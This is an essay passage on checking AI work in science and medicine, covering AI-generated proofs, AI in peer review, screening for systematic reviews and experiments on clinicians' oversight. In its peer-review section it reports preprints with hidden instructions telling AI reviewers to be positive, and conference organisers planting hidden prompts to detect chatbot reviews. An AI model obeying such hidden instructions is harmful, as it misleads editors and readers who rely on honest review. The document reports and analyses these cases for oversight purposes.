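Withholding the proof frustrated mathematicians for weeks before the committee announced on 9 November that it was putting the proof online (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). Douglas and colleagues say the experience persuaded them that a short, fixed delay is valuable because it lets an explanation of what a proof establishes appear with the proof. But they accept that the group applying such a policy should not set it. On 25 November they released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew of.

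Publishing the code seems the better policy for a proof that anyone can check by computer. A company that chooses its own reviewers may choose friendly ones, and publishing lets critics look too. However, newspapers may then report a theorem that nobody has assessed as if it were the one announced.

### Verifying an idea from AI

Mathematicians also check AI's ideas the older way, by working through them. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Other researchers were citing it within days, for instance in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a network, such as towns that need a cable between them. The new algorithm always finds it without random choices, in time roughly proportional to the network's size. Computer scientists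 had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Verifying this algorithm means proving that it finds the minimum-weight tree for every possible network and never exceeds its stated time limit. Testing it on a million networks would not prove either claim. Simplifying the argument is also a check, because replacing a complicated step with a simpler one requires knowing what the step was for, and may reveal that it never worked. It also leaves a shorter argument for the next reader.

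By their own account, the three researchers contributed little to the idea, but they had a good deal of control over the result. They could change the argument, which required understanding it. Other experts can follow the simplified proof and find any gap, so it is evidence of that work in a way that a judge's signature on a generated draft is not.

### Colleagues as reviewers

Most scientific papers contain claims that no single experiment or formal proof can settle, such as whether a statistical method suits the data. For these, scientists rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper or grant application and advise an editor or funder. AI strains peer review by helping people write more papers and tempting reviewers to let a chatbot read them. Submissions to one section of the physics preprint server arXiv rose by about 30 per cent in a year, after two decades in which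 annual growth never exceeded 8 per cent, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026).

Funders and journals have mostly restricted reviewers' use of AI. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells reviewers to disclose any use of AI and not to upload a manuscript to software that cannot keep it confidential. The publisher of *Nature* also asks reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. These rules protect confidentiality at least as much as the quality of the review. A reviewer using a model that runs on a hospital's or university's own computers could keep a paper confidential without ever reading it.

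Machine-learning conferences have set more detailed rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its 2026 meeting. One barred reviewers from using language models. The other let them use one to understand the paper and polish their text, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. The second policy's limit is sensible, because a reviewer who asks a model for the paper's weaknesses is leaving it to make the judgement that the conference wanted from the reviewer.

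Such rules are hard to enforce because a review written by a chatbot can look like any other. ICML's organisers hid instructions in the papers' files for chatbots to include particular phrases in their reviews. They rejected nearly 500 papers because an author, or a reviewer nominated by the authors, had agreed not to use AI and used it anyway. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that 21 per cent of reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026, were written entirely by AI. A detector can misjudge individual reviews, but even half that share would mean that thousands of reviews were written without a human reading the paper.

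Authors can exploit reviewers' use of AI. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. The instructions were invisible on the printed page, so they could work only on reviewers who relied on AI instead of reading the paper themselves.

AI can also help reviewers without replacing them. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a program checked reviewers' finished comments and flagged those that were vague or seemed mistaken. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. They saw it only after judging the paper, just as German radiologists saw the alert only after clearing a suspicious scan.

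In some fields AI has become better at checking answers than the people who set the standard. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems supplied by physicists, each about a day's work for a leading expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get nearly 90 per cent right. When the organisers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The organisers rechecked, agreed, and raised its score to 49 out of 50.

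The physicist Andreas Karch, who gave one of the mistaken answers, now has the model look for errors in one of his old papers each day. It nearly always raises an objection. The frequency of objections doesn't show how many are right, but a physicist can usually check one much faster than redo a whole calculation.

### Choosing studies for a systematic review

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines their results. Reviewers may start with thousands of search results and read each title and abstract to decide which studies to read in full. This is tedious, so many teams now use software for some of it. If the software wrongly excludes a study, it will usually stay out of the review, and doctors who follow the review won't learn about the study from it.

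People miss studies as well. In a randomised trial that Gartlehner and colleagues published in 2020, single reviewers missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies, while pairs of reviewers missed 3 per cent. The performance of language models varies a good deal. In a 2024 test by Guo and colleagues, a GPT model kept only 76 per cent of the papers that human reviewers had included. With carefully developed instructions, models tested by Cao and colleagues in 2025 kept 97.7 per cent of the relevant abstracts and rejected 85.2 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

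The number of relevant studies a team finds depends on how it combines people and software. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 50 are relevant, and the software performs as it did in Cao's test. The software would keep about 49 of the relevant abstracts and 733 of the irrelevant ones. The table assumes that people miss studies at the rates Gartlehner measured and that people and software err independently.

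| Arrangement | Abstracts people read | Relevant studies found, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 5,000 | 43.5 |
| Two people read everything, and either can keep a study | 10,000 | 48.5 |
| Software filters, then one person reads what is left | 782 | 42.5 |
| Software filters, then two people read what is left | 1,564 | 47.4 |
| One person and the software both read everything, and either can keep a study | 5,000 | 49.9 |

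With one reader, filtering first saves more than 4,000 readings but loses about one study, because two tests in series always miss at least as many cases as one. The last arrangement saves less work but finds the most studies, because the software can catch what the person overlooked. In practice it would do somewhat worse than 49.9, because a badly written abstract may cause both to miss the same study.

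As in cancer screening, people who see only what the software kept cannot correct its misses. They would learn little from reading a small sample of the excluded abstracts, because only about one in 4,200 is relevant. They can learn more by putting a few studies already known to be relevant among the search results and checking whether the software keeps them. The number of missed studies also doesn't measure the harm, since leaving out one large trial can change a conclusion that leaving out ten small ones would not.

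In late 2025, four organisations that set standards for such reviews, including Cochrane, issued a joint position on AI. They hold review authors responsible for the finished work and expect them to justify and report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. The position sets no single acceptable rate of missed studies, so a team can decide for itself that the software is good enough, but it must explain why.

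### Who answers for the paper

Scientific rules generally require a human author because someone has to answer for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. The medical editors' committee agrees and holds human authors responsible for everything in the manuscript, including text from a chatbot. Funders also care about originality. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI, and limited each researcher to six applications a year.

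Researchers often meet these requirements with a short statement. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) states that its authors used four AI models for writing assistance, "verified all AI-assisted content, and take full responsibility". AI played a bigger part in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), whose authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, then verified the correctness and originality of everything, including the references.

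Readers cannot tell from such a sentence how thorough the verification was. It still offers more assurance than a doctor's signature on a batch of insurance denials, because the authors publish the argument under their names. Anyone can then look for gaps in the proof and ask them about any they find.

Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should get the credit. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

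The Korean social scientist Park Han-woo reads the Leiden Declaration as a warning not to let AI's answers replace human judgement and responsibility (정, 2026, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*). Park adds that an AI-made result can be part of research if people verify, interpret and revise it and take final responsibility.

The companies have a point about honesty. If Claude produced the argument, a list of human authors gives a false impression of where it came from. The spanning-tree paper would give the same impression without its frank statement. But the declaration's supporters have the better argument about responsibility. Claude can't lose a job or a reputation over a false theorem, and no editor can require it to correct one. A company can, in principle, lose its reputation or be required to make a correction, but a reader who sees "OpenAI" on the title page still doesn't know which person understood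 the proof.

A paper could state which model produced which idea and separately name a person who guarantees the result, as some medical journals already require. For the Yang–Mills proof, that person would have had to vouch for the formal statement and for the credit given to earlier work, and the committee found problems with both.

### Proofs that nobody understands

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof checker Lean had verified this proof and some of the others, but that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without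 AI's help. It used a strange new construction and cited earlier work without explaining why it applied. 虎嗅网 reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew similar complaints, although independent researchers had confirmed it.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had warned about this. In their declaration, posted by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them only a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb them, and that rushed announcements will leave out explanations and credit to earlier work.

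In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends using such results. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that building on formally verified proofs adds to what mathematicians can do, and that they can work out later which parts are worth understanding.

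In the same article, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the medallists criticize their own profession too little. Universities have rewarded people for the number of results they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for producing so many. Doğan would have liked the declaration to push for changes in how mathematicians evaluate one another.

Nguyen is right that people can safely use a verified theorem without understanding its proof, provided that someone has checked the statement. In that respect it is more trustworthy than a long human proof that only a few experts have read. But the comparison with the classification of finite simple groups is limited, because different people understood different parts of that proof and could answer questions about them. For some of OpenAI's results, people with questions could at first only put them to the model.

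A person who relies on a proof that nobody understands can still choose the question, check the formal statement and decide what to use the answer for. But they can't easily tell what would happen if the question changed slightly. Someone who understands why the spanning-tree algorithm works can say which step would fail if every link ran in only one direction. A person without that understanding has to ask the AI again, and may not know which new question is worth asking.

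This may not matter much to an engineer who needs one reliable algorithm, but it matters more to a student learning to do research, or to a profession that wants to judge where AI should look next. The medallists' declaration is about these losses, and a computer-checked proof doesn't prevent them. Paying mathematicians to explain and simplify AI's proofs, and counting that work when they apply for jobs, would help more than discouraging companies from finding the proofs.

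In physics, a theory can be free of contradictions and still be false. Testing quantum effects of gravity would take machines far beyond present technology. As 虎嗅网 points out, AI could produce a consistent theory of quantum gravity that nobody can test. A proof assistant could confirm that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but physicists would still not know whether the theory describes the universe.

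## How to make human review work and test whether it does

Most decisions in hospitals and courts can't wait for an experiment or a checked proof, so someone still has to review the algorithm's recommendations. How well they do this depends partly on their working conditions. In a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four things reviewers need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they want hospitals to provide for all four from the time a system is bought until it is retired.

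This list overlaps with the philosophical conditions of control, but a hospital manager can check it more easily. Knowledge might mean that the radiologist has a short record of the patients on whom the program does badly. Time can be calculated, since a hospital that expects 300 checks in an eight-hour shift allows 96 seconds for each, without a break. The radiologist has no real authority if every override needs a senior colleague's signature. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and what power to reverse it, and how they document the review.

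An institution can specify all this and still not provide it. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call much human oversight of medical AI symbolic. They argue that working constraints prevent clinicians from properly questioning the output, and that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale no earlier tool could. They also argue that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. In many poorer countries, where a clinician may have very many patients, they think requiring a human to be constantly available is unrealistic and may even add to the risk.

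Giving clinicians more time per case would ease the constraints on them but do little about the harms to particular groups. If a program does badly on elderly women from one minority, a doctor who sees three such patients a month has little chance of noticing, even when reviewing each case carefully.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Reviewers also have to stay good at the task themselves. In addition to the usual conditions, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* requires that clinicians be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents,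 software that carries out tasks in many steps. These supervisors must approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely.

The best-known medical evidence is the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study, in which experienced doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI assistance fell by six percentage points after their clinics introduced AI. The study compared 795 examinations before the introduction with 648 after it. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and it occurred in every centre, though The Hospitalist reports that its size varied greatly.

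A Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
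|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

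The Polish study also measured doctors' performance without AI while they were still using it in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a hospital whose reviewers use the program every day, since they, like the Polish doctors, are still using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

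Other evidence points away from deskilling but is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Over three years, however, the doctors could have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better without it, but the study was based on existing records and included only six doctors.

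Deskilling is therefore a real possibility but has not been established. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue. Practice without the AI also shows how well staff do alone, but a hospital would have to pool its results, because reliably detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes roughly 800 examinations before the change and 800 after.

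### Judging before seeing the advice

The recommendation may still sway a skilled reviewer who has enough time. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making the reviewer think first, for example by recording a judgement before seeing the advice. Early results were encouraging.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once, but they still followed some that they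 would have done better to ignore. People liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge-first approach on 48 people with medical training: 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

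In fact the researchers had edited the AI's answers so that they got worse as the test went on. The answers were correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half listened and answered first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

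Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. People who judged before seeing the AI's answer gave first answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, so the later sounds do not seem to have been harder. But these people gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. In the last block, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain that gap, but the experiment gives no sign that judging first helped.

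Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Those who judged first also became less confident in their first answers, although these had not got worse, and their confidence dropped before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

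A real program is unlikely to go from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases. The participants also had no patient to examine, and nearly half of them reported no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. The experiment can't show how often doctors in a clinic would miss a failing program, but it shows that someone can form a correct opinion, write it down and still abandon it a moment later.

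Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second, a minimum, is that they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants failed the first standard, scoring 81 per cent when the AI scored 90. In the later blocks they passed it but failed the second, because they would have done better without the AI. The AI got every answer wrong in the last block, so a single right answer was enough to pass the first standard. A hospital needs to check both standards, because it may need to change or drop the review if the first isn't met, and the AI if the second isn't.

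Other recent results are closer to Schlicker's than to Buçinca's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had to start the task before getting advice did no better overall. When advice was available on request, people asked for it if they were unsure and then followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

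Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the algorithm's recommendation may also benefit less from good advice. Diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had, according to research cited in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026).

Recording a first judgement is still worthwhile for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues could tell that the AI was making people worse only because half of them had written down an answer before seeing its advice. A hospital or court that never collects unassisted judgements can't tell whether it is failing the second standard. Practice at judging alone may also help preserve skill, although nobody has shown this yet. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's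 aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor made an independent assessment first. But that trust would be partly misplaced if the doctor then gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice.

### Explanations and warning lights

Early evidence gave little support to the idea that explaining a recommendation helps a reviewer find its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians advice from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When it came with an explanation showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and chance could explain the difference.

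Spitzer and colleagues got a better result with explanations in words. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats made no significant difference.

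| Form of advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. They did better mostly by accepting more of the right ones, and the model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases compared with 75). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the list of five. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so none of the formats met the first of Schlicker's standards.

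Explanations may help most when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A doctor can check a program's finding of a left wrist fracture in seconds if the program marks the line on the X-ray, but a page of reasoning about a rare disease may take as much thought to check as the original diagnosis.

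A third approach is to tell reviewers which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues had earlier shown that errors in ChatGPT's advice mislead even AI-trained doctors. They tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), giving 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating (red, amber or green) from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

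Although the researchers call this a nudge, it worked more like a second test, because it gave the doctors new evidence as well as a reason to pay attention. A second test depends on its errors being independent of the first test's. The researchers had written the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were unlikely to repeat them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would then wrongly reassure the doctor. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

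### Counting what reviewers catch

Since none of these remedies works reliably everywhere, an organisation has to test its own reviewers. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it doesn't show whether review improves decisions. Suppose a hospital's program makes 50,000 decisions a year between two options, such as recalling a patient or not, and gets 2,000 of them wrong. A reviewer who overrides 5 per cent of them at random, without looking at the cases, will fix 100 errors and spoil 2,400 right answers. The hospital ends up with 4,300 wrong decisions instead of 2,000, while its records show 2,500 overrides, which make the reviewer look independent.

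A planted-error test measures the reviewers more directly. The hospital mixes recommendations it knows are wrong in with the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 130 of 200, the catch rate is 65 per cent, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 58 and 72 per cent. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, about 700 of the program's 2,000 errors would pass the review each year, with a likely range of 560 to 840.

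The hospital also has to count how often reviewers override correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It can do this by including cases where it knows the program was correct.

| Reviewer | Share overridden | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 5.0% | 100 | 2,400 | 4,300 |
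| Catches 65% of errors, spoils 1% of right answers | 3.6% | 1,300 | 480 | 1,180 |
| Catches 65% of errors, spoils 3% of right answers | 5.5% | 1,300 | 1,440 | 2,140 |

The last two reviewers catch errors equally well, but one nearly halves the number of wrong decisions while the other increases it. Because the algorithm is right far more often than it is wrong, a reviewer who catches 65 per cent of its errors does more harm than good if they also change more than about 2.7 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. This calculation treats a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad.

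Even the better reviewer has met only the first of Schlicker's standards. To check the second, the hospital would have to have reviewers judge a similar set of cases without the program's advice. If they made mistakes at a rate of only 1,000 in 50,000 cases, the hospital would do better without the program, provided it could spare the extra time.

If the planted errors are too obvious, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. The program's own past mistakes are more realistic, but the hospital knows only about those that somebody discovered, which may have been easier to spot. Planted errors should also be rare, since people look harder when they expect mistakes. Adding 200 to a year's 50,000 cases raises the error rate only from 4 to 4.4 per cent, which nobody is likely to notice.

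Results for individual reviewers can mislead. If 20 people share the 200 errors, each sees ten, and about one in ten reviewers whose true catch rate is 65 per cent will catch four or fewer by chance. The test is therefore better suited to judging the procedure than to disciplining staff. For example, a hospital could run it before and after reducing the number of scans per shift to see whether the extra time changes the catch rate.

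### Where planting errors is too dangerous

A planted error can hurt someone if the reviewer misses it. For scans, a hospital can largely avoid this risk by using old images from patients whose diagnosis is now certain, putting invented names on them, and keeping the reports out of clinical use. Even then, a fictitious scan in an emergency queue could delay a real one. This method doesn't work at the bedside, where the doctor has to see a real patient. Giving the doctor false advice about that patient would require someone else to step in whenever the doctor missed the error, and that person could fail too.

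Testing judges by giving them a false risk score about a real defendant would be indefensible. The defendant might go to jail because of it, and even if someone corrected the score within the hour, defence lawyers would have good reason to distrust every other score. Judges could take the test on closed or invented cases instead, but they would know that nobody's liberty was at stake, and they would probably have more time than in a real bail hearing.

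An individual defendant also has no correct risk score in the way that a tumour has a correct diagnosis. Testers could plant a mistake in the facts behind the score, such as another person's convictions, and see whether the judge notices. That would test whether judges check the file, but testing whether they can spot a misleading score when the file is accurate requires outcomes from many cases.

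### Patterns that no single reviewer sees

Some failures become visible only across many cases. Suppose a program normally flags 5 per cent of scans, and a radiologist who reads 40 a day sees two flags on average. If a software update doubles the rate, the average rises to four. Even before the update, the radiologist would see four or more flags about one day in seven by chance, so a few such days would not seem strange. At a hospital that processes 2,000 scans a week, the weekly number of flags would rise from about 100 to about 200, far outside the usual variation.

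This is why Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, using tools that track changes in how common a disease appears to be and in how the program treats different groups. Gaube and colleagues put two layers of oversight above the radiologist who corrects a single report. At the systemic level, a developer watches for drift and retrains the program if necessary, and at the compliance level, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and might use patients' reports to demand retraining. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors kept trusting a meaningless AI label even though they had seen outcomes case by case, which illustrates the need for the upper layers.

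Reviewers' notes can contribute to this monitoring. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* discusses a program that reads prostate scans and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. Users who notice a poor image, or a result that doesn't fit the scan, should also send the case to a radiologist and record why. A single note is weak evidence of a wider problem, but thirty in a month about the same scanner would give the hospital good reason to check it.

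A program can start flagging the wrong scans without changing how many it flags, so the hospital must also link the program's results to biopsies and later diagnoses, including those of patients it cleared. Courts can similarly compare risk scores with missed court dates and new arrests. If people with a score of 5 now miss court no more often than people with a score of 2, the score is no longer useful, but a judge who hears a few such cases a month could not know this. The comparison would need to account for the court seeing outcomes only for people who were released.

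Developers can compare many hospitals and may notice when a program fails at only one of them, but they have a commercial reason to play down bad results. A hospital that has paid for a program and reorganised its staff around it may also be reluctant to find fault. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Shifting liability is probably more practical, because a hospital that has to pay for undetected failures has a reason to look for them. A community body could act when the hospital won't, but it would need access to the data and someone able to analyse it.

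Suspending a program also requires a way to carry on without it. A hospital may keep using an AI it knows to be faulty if it has cut its radiology staff to the number it needs with the AI and has never had them practise reading scans without it.
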